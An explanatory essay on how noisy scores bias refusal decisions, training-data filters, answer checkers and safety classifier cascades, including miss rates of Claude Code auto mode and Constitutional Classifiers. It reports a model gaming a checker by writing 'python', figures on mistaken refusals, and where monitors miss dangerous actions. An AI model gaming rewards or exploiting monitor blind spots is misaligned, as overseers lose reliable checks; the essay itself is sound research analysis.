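Graded answers reduce the effect of noise. Suppose the level of detail falls linearly from full at a harm score of 1 to none at a score of 3. With noise of σ = 0.5, a request with a true score of 1.9 receives about 55% of full detail on average, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. A cut-off at 2 would refuse the same request 42% of the time and answer it in full otherwise. Noise adds almost no bias near the middle of the range, but it reduces the average detail near a score of 1, where detail starts to fall, and increases it near 3, where detail reaches zero.

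The reward can still be biased, because random errors in h and s leave the average product unchanged only if they are uncorrelated. A grader that overrates both the safety and the helpfulness of polished responses would give those responses too much reward. Errors can also only lower s for a perfectly compliant response, because its correct score is already the maximum of 1.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe-completions. Safe-completions improved safety on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Safety stayed similar on clearly harmless or malicious requests, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. In a separate comparison, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe,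 compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

Failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, carried moderate or high potential for harm. The figure for o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, was 42.7%. The models differ in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of the gap.

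The experiments did not measure how much of the improvement came from reducing the effect of noise. The helpfulness scale also favored the new method, because it gave a plain refusal the lowest score and a useful alternative a higher one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal boundary and only makes refusals more constructive. A mistaken refusal then harms the user less, but noise still determines which requests near the boundary are refused.

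## Training data that has passed a noisy filter

Developers also use scores to decide which texts, answers and human judgments a model learns from. A filtering error affects every model trained on the filtered data, whereas a wrong refusal affects only one request. The resulting bias is harder to find if the developer has deleted the rejected items.

### One cut-off for groups with unequal noise

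Suppose a developer scores documents for quality and keeps those above a cut-off t. Half are everyday prose and half are specialist text. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the scorer is unbiased for both. Its noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 for everyday prose but 1 for specialist text, which it finds harder to assess. The share of a group that passes is

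1 − Φ(t / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By Arbuzov's rule, more noise increases this share when t is above the average quality. With a cut-off of 2, 7.9% of the specialist documents pass and 3.7% of the everyday ones, so specialist text makes up 68% of the kept data. The specialist documents that pass are also worse, with an average true quality of 1.32 compared with 1.96.

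A lenient cut-off instead removes a larger share of the noisier group. A filter that drops documents scoring below −2 removes 7.9% of the specialist documents and 3.7% of the others.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect in hiring and college admissions. It proves that, for normally distributed quality and noise, keeping the same share of each group gives a better selection than a single cut-off, except when the filter keeps exactly half of all candidates and the two rules coincide. The best rule shrinks each score according to its group's reliability, then applies a common cut-off. The table applies these rules to the example, each keeping 5.8% of all documents.

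| Rule | Specialist text kept | Everyday prose kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for raw scores | 7.9% | 3.7% | 1.52 |
| Same share of each group | 5.8% | 5.8% | 1.60 |
| Same cut-off for shrunken scores | 3.7% | 7.9% | 1.63 |

Equal shares provide about three-quarters of the possible improvement, and the developer doesn't need to know how noisy the scores are. But the proof assumes that both groups have the same true quality. If one group is really better, equal shares can make the selection worse.

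A filter can also be biased against a dialect or topic from the start. Suppose the scorer marks one dialect down by 0.5, with noise of σ = 0.5. The share of that dialect's documents scoring above 2 then falls from 3.7% to 1.3%, and the share scoring below −2 rises from 3.7% to 9.0%. The filter therefore keeps fewer of the dialect's documents at either cut-off, whereas it keeps more of a noisier group's documents at the strict cut-off of 2 and fewer at the lenient cut-off of −2.

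Comparing a group's share at two cut-offs is therefore a useful first test, but it is not conclusive, because a group whose true quality varies more shows the same pattern as one with noisier scores. Scoring a sample of documents several times helps to distinguish the two cases, at least when the noise varies between scorings.

### Reward model offsets between prompts

A filter that ranks responses from many prompts together can also go wrong because a reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts. Reward models are usually trained by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so training does not correct a constant added to all the scores for that prompt. The constant doesn't affect best-of-n, which also compares responses to the same prompt. But if two prompts each have responses worth 1, 2 and 3, and the reward model adds 3 to all the scores for the second prompt, a filter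 that keeps the top half will keep only responses to the second prompt.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how such offsets affect data selection. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores, but essentially none of the variance in the human ratings. This suggests that much of the difference in scores between prompts is error.

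The obvious correction is to subtract each prompt's average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on the older HelpSteer data, estimating each average from twelve separately generated responses, and kept the top 30% of responses. Without the subtraction, the six reward models selected responses with an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction lowered that average for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

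On this dataset, prompts accounted for 26% of the variance in human ratings, so some prompts did have better responses than others. Subtracting the averages removed these real differences along with the error. When the researchers used separate data to choose how much of the average to subtract, the best amount was almost always zero.

Training the reward model on each prompt's average human rating, rather than only on differences within prompts, raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.095 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.118 points for one with 1.7 billion. The models trained only on differences were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, so a benchmark that tests only such rankings would score the worse filter higher. It is still unclear whether better selection leads to a better language model. A preliminary test found no difference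 between models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the subtraction.

### Answers that a checker accepted

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes, generates several answers to each problem and trains a model on those with a correct final answer. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and the checker accepts a share s of right answers and f of wrong ones, the proportion of wrong answers among those it accepts is

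(1 − p) × f / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

If a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, wrong answers make up 1.3% of the accepted answers to a problem the model solves 80% of the time, 17% if it solves the problem 20% of the time, and 50% if it solves it 5% of the time. The training data is therefore least accurate on the hardest problems, even though the checker is equally reliable on every problem and doesn't favor any particular kind of wrong answer.

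Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts review mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions faulty on problems where the model needed two attempts to pass the checker, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. A language-model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged only 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6%, so a developer who relied on it would have greatly underestimated how many solutions were faulty.

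The increase is smaller than the formula predicts for a constant f. If 28% of accepted solutions are faulty when one in two attempts passes, more than 90% should be faulty when one in six or seven passes. Wrong solutions may pass less often on harder problems. The number of attempts is also a noisy measure of difficulty, since a fairly easy problem can take six attempts through bad luck.

Many of these faults are probably correct final answers with invalid reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that such solutions may limit self-improvement, because a model that trains on them may learn flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 problems on which every correct answer from a baseline model rested on faulty reasoning. The rate of such solutions was 4 in 29 for GPT-5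 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. The researchers chose the problems for this fault, so these rates are not typical. Repeating the check of the final answer would never detect this fault.

Checkers also reject right answers. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong, and found that 38.5% were right. The most common cause was a difference in language, for example when the answer key or the response used words instead of symbols. This error removes certain kinds of right answers from the training data rather than adding wrong ones.

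*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews measurements of both kinds of error. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model checker had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. At the language-model checker's rates, 29% of accepted answers would be wrong even on problems that the model generating the answers solves half the time.

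### How much harm the wrong answers do

Rao and colleagues' results give only limited support to their argument that generating many answers per problem harms training by finding more false positives. They tested this with iterative DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, then uses the new model to generate the next pairs. Llama-3.1-8B's final accuracy fell from 21.7% with two answers per problem to 20.7% with sixteen, but Qwen3-4B's rose from 56.7% to 57.8%. When they fixed the number of training pairs at 5,000, Llama's accuracy was 21.3% with two answers and 21.4% with sixteen.

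One-fifth of the answer keys were also replaced with "0". The system found a response matching the false key 28.1% of the time with sixteen answers per problem, compared with 4.3% with two. Yet after four rounds, accuracy was 19.1% with sixteen answers and 12.7% with two. Generating fewer answers let in fewer errors but also left fewer useful examples.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one reinforcement learning experiment they review, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". The second error did more damage because a model can learn to write "python" but can't learn to produce random errors. False rejections can also teach odd habits. One model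 started answering in Chinese when the checker rejected English.

Other systematic errors offer no such shortcut. When researchers replaced correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers sometimes try to reduce noise by removing human raters who contradict themselves. This works as intended if inconsistent raters have the same views on average as consistent ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the two groups' average views differed in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a rater as inconsistent on two similar prompts if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

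The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on the filtered ratings would therefore learn a stricter standard of harm.

Some of those verdicts would probably have changed anyway, because removing the same number of raters at random also flips close majorities. The shift toward higher ratings is better evidence of bias.

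The cause of that shift is less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, but the limits of the scale could produce part of the pattern. Suppose two raters have the same noise, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Without it, one would score two equivalent prompts at 60 and the other would score them at 95. With it, the first rater's two scores will differ by at least 15 points about 59% of the time, but the second rater's will do so only 39% of the time, because many of those scores are capped at 100. A filter for consistency would tend to keep the second, stricter rater.

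The median rater also contradicted themselves on 36.7% of similar pairs in PluriHarms and 56.4% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the difference in raters' consistency, so developers cannot easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

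Keeping all the raters and averaging their labels is not always right either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that averaging recovers the target only if each label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters improves a reward model. Before discarding raters, a developer can at least check whether their average judgment differs from that of the raters who remain.

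### Repeated rounds of generating and filtering

A small bias can grow when each model trains on the filtered output of the one before. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a loop in which users see several outputs and pick one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is their reward for it. The next model trains only on the chosen outputs. With many outputs to choose from, the probability of an output x changes from p(x) to

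p(x) × e^(r(x)), divided by a constant.

A preference therefore compounds with each round. If two styles start out equally common and users value one 0.1 more than the other, the preferred style's share rises to 73% after 10 rounds and 99% after 50. Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a loop eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward.

Random variation in the users' choices does not cause this drift, because the expected shares stay the same when r does not differ. But unequal noise in the rewards can have the same effect as a preference. If the rewards contain fresh normal noise each time, a group whose noise has standard deviation σ gains an average factor of e^(σ²/2), by Jensen's inequality. With standard deviations of 1 in one group and 0.5 in the other, this is equivalent to preferring the noisier group by 0.375, and its share would grow from 50% to about 98% in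 ten rounds with no difference in true reward.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues used a classifier's confidence as the reward. The reward did not explicitly favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The mix of classes became steadily more uneven over the rounds of training. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

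Real data offer less protection when someone manipulates the filter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to counter the manipulation. Users' preferences may also change in response to the model, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) shows that this can change where the training loop settles.

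Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, explain why filtering can help at first and do harm later. In their linear regression model, a verifier accepts examples that are close to the predictions of its own estimate, which may be wrong. Early rounds improve the model because filtering reduces some of the random error caused by the small original dataset. Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but does not change the end point, so the verifier's bias determines the final error.

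They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator became nearly as good as one trained directly on those images. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or began to get worse.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that even a perfect verifier can preserve the old model's errors. Suppose each question is a number x and the correct answer is x, but the model always answers 1.2x. A verifier that accepts errors of at most 0.1 keeps only the answers to questions between −0.5 and 0.5. These answers all still equal 1.2x, so a model retrained on them will keep answering 1.2x.

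Randomness in the answers solves this problem. If the model adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the verifier accepts only about 8% of the answers, but these are spread almost evenly around the correct values. Retraining on enough of them removes nearly all the error, but too much noise leaves too few accepted examples. Sheen and Zhou also found that a tighter cut-off can increase the error when retraining updates only some of the model's parameters.

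### Weighting, random retention and Heckman models

Inverse-probability weighting gives each kept item a weight of one divided by its chance of being kept. In the first example, each specialist document that passes gets a weight of 1/0.079, and each everyday document gets 1/0.037. These weights give the two groups equal influence again and raise the weighted average quality from 1.52 to 1.64. Weighting does not remove documents that passed by luck within each group, and it cannot represent items that had no chance of being kept.

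A developer can keep a random sample of the items that the filter would reject, so that each has some chance of entering the training data. Research on lending and hiring uses the same idea, since decision-makers there learn outcomes only for the people they accept. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) says that a common remedy is to accept some cases that would otherwise fail. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) limits how far below the cut-off these exceptions can go, which leads to smaller losses than choosing them entirely at random.

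A developer could keep 10% of the training documents scoring between 1 and 2 and give each a weight of 10. This would show what the cut-off of 2 excludes, except for documents scoring below 1. In a safety filter, the extra documents are better used only for measurement, since training on them could teach the model harmful content.

Weighting fails when something the developer has not recorded affects both selection and quality. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Selection on Unobservables Defeats Importance Weighting". Suppose humor raises a document's filter score and its later user rating, but the developer records only its topic and length. The documents on an unpopular topic that pass the filter are then unusually funny. Weighting by topic and length does not correct for this, so the weighted ratings overstate how well users would rate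 the topic as a whole.

The economist James Heckman's selection model addresses this case with two equations, one for whether an item passes and one for its outcome. It assumes that the random errors in the two equations are jointly normal. The average outcome among items that pass is then

predicted outcome + c × φ(z) / Φ(z),

where φ is the standard normal density, z measures how likely the item was to pass, and c reflects how strongly the two errors are related. The second term is large for items that were unlikely to pass, because those needed the most luck. Estimating c separately lets the model subtract this effect, but it requires data on the features of rejected items.

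The Heckman correction works best with a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) warns that choosing the wrong variable can make the results unreliable. A developer can create a valid one by randomly assigning documents to a stricter or more lenient cut-off. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) offers a related method for yes-or-no outcomes that estimates the missing labels of rejected items.

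### A second checker or an adjusted loss

Unlike these methods, an independent second checker can identify which accepted answers are wrong. In the example with a 5% success rate, if both checkers have the same error rates and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept an answer reduces the proportion of wrong answers from 50% to 5%. If half of the wrong answers that pass the first checker also pass the second, the proportion is still about 34%. Such overlap is likely when the checkers are similar models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

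A second checker can also recover correct answers that the first one rejected. TinyV's small verifier examines only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

Another option is to adjust the training objective for known error rates. With rewards of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, the corrected reward is

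(reward − f) / (s − f).

If the filter accepts s = 95% of correct answers and f = 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.056 and a rejected one gets −0.056. Wrong answers then receive zero on average, because the many small penalties offset the few large rewards. A pipeline that trains only on accepted answers loses this correction, because it discards the penalties.

A variant in Gupta and Joshi's review needs only the rate of false rejections, which a small verifier can estimate by checking about 10% of rejected answers. When false rejections depended on the answer's format, the variant scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Even when given the true error rates, the variant failed if the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, because those errors depended on the question. In that case, only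 rechecking the answer keys worked.

A developer can also use an unreliable checker without a hard cut-off. In another study from the same review, models trained on the most common answer among their own attempts. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that an outside checker accepted were right, but giving accepted answers more weight in the count improved results in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using the same checker as a filter made results worse.

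## Classifier cascades and repeated checks

Safety systems often check the same request, response or conversation more than once, mainly to save money. A large language model can read every exchange and catch subtle problems, but it may cost as much to run as the model it monitors. A cascade lowers this cost by running a cheap classifier on everything and sending only some items to an expensive one.

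The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a cascade to decide whether an action can run without the user's approval. A fast first stage errs toward blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The table follows 10,000 actions through the cascade at these rates, assuming that 1% are dangerous.

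| Step | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the first stage | 100 | 9,900 |
| Allowed by the first stage | 7 | 9,058 |
| Sent to the second stage | 93 | 842 |
| Allowed by the second stage | 10 | 802 |
| Blocked | 83 | 40 |

The second stage handles only 935 actions and removes 95% of the false alarms. But it releases 10 dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, and it never receives the 7 that the first stage missed. The 17% miss rate was estimated from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

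### Requiring every flag or only one

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which is an AND rule. If two stages catch shares s₁ and s₂ of harmful items and their errors are independent, together they catch s₁ × s₂. Stages that catch 98% and 95% therefore catch 93.1% together, which is fewer than either stage catches alone. The rule also reduces false alarms. If the stages independently flag 10% and 1% of harmless items, only 0.1% get both flags.

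Under an OR rule, any single flag is enough to block, and the directions are reversed. The same two stages now miss only 2% × 5% = 0.1% of harmful items, but false alarms accumulate. If each of m independent checks has a false-alarm rate of f, they stop a harmless conversation with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m.

If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a single alarm stops the conversation, 20 independent checks stop 9.5% of harmless conversations. This stopping rule biases the outcome even if every check is equally accurate.

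*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with an OR rule at two levels. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output, and either can block. The output classifier also rescores the response after every token and stops it once a score crosses the threshold, so a long response goes through hundreds of checks.

The highest of these scores decides the outcome, and it is too high on average for the same reason as a best-of-n winner's score. Over 1,000 tokens with independent normal errors, the largest error averages 3.24 standard deviations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reduces this problem by averaging scores over 16 tokens during training and using a similar moving average in deployment. If errors were independent, averaging over 16 tokens would cut the average largest error from 3.24 to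 at most about 0.81 single-token standard deviations. Errors on neighboring tokens are probably correlated, which makes both the problem and the benefit of averaging smaller.

### Shared errors

Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same items. If ρ is the correlation between their catches on harmful items, the share that both catch is

s₁s₂ + ρ × √(s₁(1 − s₁) × s₂(1 − s₂)).

If the first stage catches 98% and the second catches 95%, the correlation between them can be at most 0.62. At that value, the second stage catches nothing that the first missed.

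| Correlation | Caught if both must flag | Caught if either can flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 98.4% |
| 0.62 | 95.0% | 98.0% |

Correlation between checks makes the AND rule less harmful and the OR rule less useful, and it limits the growth of false alarms. Suppose half of the 0.5% false-alarm rate comes from fixed features of a conversation, which trigger every check, and the other half comes from noise that is independent in each check. Twenty checks then stop 5.1% of harmless conversations instead of 9.5%. If fixed features cause all the false alarms, 20 checks stop only 0.5%, but rerunning the same classifier cannot correct any of them.

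In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among the approval requests in a coding session. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors were independent of auto mode's. If either could block a command, the catch rate would therefore rise from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%, compared with 90.5% if the errors were independent.

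The study also shows that a person's checks become less reliable over a session. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so these rates may not match ordinary use.

### Calibration after the first stage

The first stage changes the mix of items that reach the second. In the auto mode example, dangerous actions make up 1% of all actions but 10% of those sent to the second stage. A second-stage score calibrated on all traffic may therefore be wrong for the items sent there.

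Suppose 10% of all actions with a certain second-stage score are dangerous. The first stage flags 93.4% of dangerous actions and 8.5% of harmless ones. If its flag is independent evidence, it multiplies the odds of danger by 93.4/8.5, or about 11, which raises the probability from 10% to 55%. If the second classifier already uses all the information behind the flag, the probability stays at 10%. Real systems probably fall between these extremes, so the score usually understates the risk of actions that the first stage escalates. A developer who sets a refusal threshold by weighing the harm of blocking a harmless action against the harm of allowing a dangerous one would then block too few escalated actions.

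*COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which pairs a small safety classifier with a larger one, observes that earlier safety cascades rarely correct miscalibrated probabilities. It bases its escalation rule on probabilities calibrated with validation data. Changing the first stage or its threshold also changes the mix of escalated items, so the second stage then has to be recalibrated.

### Misses that nobody examines

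A developer who labels only escalated items will overestimate the share of harmful items the system catches. In the example above, the second stage blocks 89% of the dangerous actions it receives, but the whole cascade blocks only 83%. The first stage appears to miss nothing in this sample because the sample contains only items it flagged.

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who screened positive. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, the screening test's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, then looks too high. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, looks too low.

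*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients. For each screening result, the Begg and Greenes correction takes the share of verified patients who have the disease and applies it to everyone with that result.

| Screening result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated with cancer | Estimated without cancer |
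|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 350 |

Among only the patients who had biopsies, the sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and the specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The corrected sensitivity is 66.7/116.7, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350/383.3, or 91%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests.

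The correction assumes that patients with the same screening result are equally likely to be verified whether or not they are ill. In a cascade, a random audit of unescalated items meets this condition, but user complaints do not, because people complain about the failures they notice. The calculation is a form of inverse-probability weighting, in which the audited items represent the unexamined ones like them.

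According to the same simulation study, these corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, which is the usual situation in safety monitoring. Suppose a first stage escalates 55,000 of a million requests, and reviewers find 1,000 harmful ones among them. An audit of 1,000 of the other 945,000 requests then finds two harmful ones. This gives an estimate of 1,890 missed harmful requests and a sensitivity of 35%, but the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 13% to 81%. Even if the audit finds no harmful requests, the sensitivity could be as low as 26%.

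Auditing more heavily just below the escalation threshold can make the estimated number of misses more precise if the misses are concentrated there. Suppose 1,800 of the 1,890 misses are among 45,000 requests that score just below the threshold. Drawing half of the audit sample from those requests cuts the standard error of the estimate from about 1,300 to 560. The other half is still necessary because it is the only way to find harmful requests that scored far below the threshold.

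Auto mode's published miss rate has the same weakness. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier also tends to miss those, the true miss rate is above 17%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that a stress test by researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich found a miss rate of 81.0% and a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. The test used 253 actions in scenarios that varied how specific and how risky the request was, so it doesn't measure ordinary use either.

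Anthropic's later comparison of auto mode with manual approval used only sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These shares depend on the number of false flags as well as the amount of harm. If the pipeline raised twice as many false flags in one mode, that mode's share would fall by about half even if the two modes were equally safe.

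### Constitutional Classifiers and activation probes

The original Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and response together. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and finally a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the monitored model's internal activity. The table gives their figures for each version.

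| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for 77% of the total compute. A probe needs almost no extra compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations the probe uses. The final system escalated about 5.5% of traffic during a month-long trial and used roughly one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

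The refusal rates include correct refusals, so they are not false-alarm rates, but they are low enough to show that false alarms were rare. A threshold set on one dataset can also transfer poorly to another. The researchers set the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but it refused 0.038% of production traffic.

For escalated exchanges, the final system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's and compares the sum with a threshold, instead of using a pure AND rule. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. They chose the weights on the test data, which slightly favors the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well.

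*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposed probes as the first stage of a cascade. Its probes ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time on average, about as well as medium-sized language models. Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

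This cascade deferred about 8% of requests and had a lower weighted error than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The weighting counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Deferring requests beyond the best point increased the error, because the language model then replaced probe decisions that were more reliable than its own. However, the error bars were wide, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best point from a curve drawn on the test data, which probably slightly understates the error at that point.

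Escalation rates also depend on the mix of requests. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) paired a 147-million-parameter classifier with an 8-billion-parameter one and reported F1 scores on a difficult multilingual benchmark. F1 combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale up to 100. When the cascade escalated 43% of prompts and 35% of responses, it scored 77.4 on prompts and 65.0 on responses. Escalating 62% of prompts and 58% of responses raised these scores to 81.1 and 70.2.

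### Judges that escalate when unsure

Developers use similar cascades to evaluate models. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses language models to judge which of two responses people would prefer. A cheap judge picks a response if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger judge. The last judge can abstain. The paper measures each judge's confidence by having it simulate several annotators, based on examples of annotators' choices, and checking how far the simulated annotators agree.

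The goal was for the system to agree with people on at least 85% of the pairs it judged. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 pairs in each to set thresholds.

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| Cascade that takes stated confidence at face value | 79.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold that meets the target on the sample | 60.9% | 54.4% |
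| Cascade with statistically tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third method fails almost half the time, for the same reason that a refusal threshold does when it is tuned to match its target on a small sample. The last method requires an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate to stay below 15%. It needed GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its judgments, but with five simulated annotators it still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much and covered 60.9% of pairs.

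The guarantee applies only to the pairs that the system judges, which are easier than the ones it leaves out. People agreed 90% of the time on judged pairs and 82% on the others. A developer who compares two models only on the judged pairs may therefore learn little about how they differ on harder ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an uncertain judge search the web before it abstains. Items on which it still abstains are labeled for human review but excluded from the evaluation, so its error guarantee also applies only to judged items.

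*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a cheap judge that returns probabilities without a written explanation, and lets a stronger judge decide the uncertain cases. Asking a model to state its confidence can be much less reliable. In a pilot test in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna chose an answer to 60% of legal questions with no correct option, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Rejecting answers below 0.90 greatly reduced these mistakes, but finding such a threshold requires labeled data.

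### When confidence is a sound basis for escalation

Low confidence in the first classifier does not mean that the second will do better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule escalates an item when

P(second is right) − P(first is right) > c,

where c is the cost of using the second classifier. The first classifier's confidence is enough if it ranks items in the same order as this difference. That happens, for example, when its confidence is accurate and the second classifier is equally reliable on every item.

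Suppose the first classifier is right 60% of the time on unclear requests in two languages, and the second is right 95% of the time in one language and 55% in the other. A confidence rule escalates requests in both languages equally, although escalation lowers accuracy in the other language from 60% to 55%. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify two other cases where confidence can fail. If the labels are random for some items, neither classifier can do better than chance on them, so escalating them wastes money. And if the data changes after training, the first classifier's confidence may no longer match its accuracy. In all three cases, training a small model to predict the benefit of escalation can work much better than relying on confidence.

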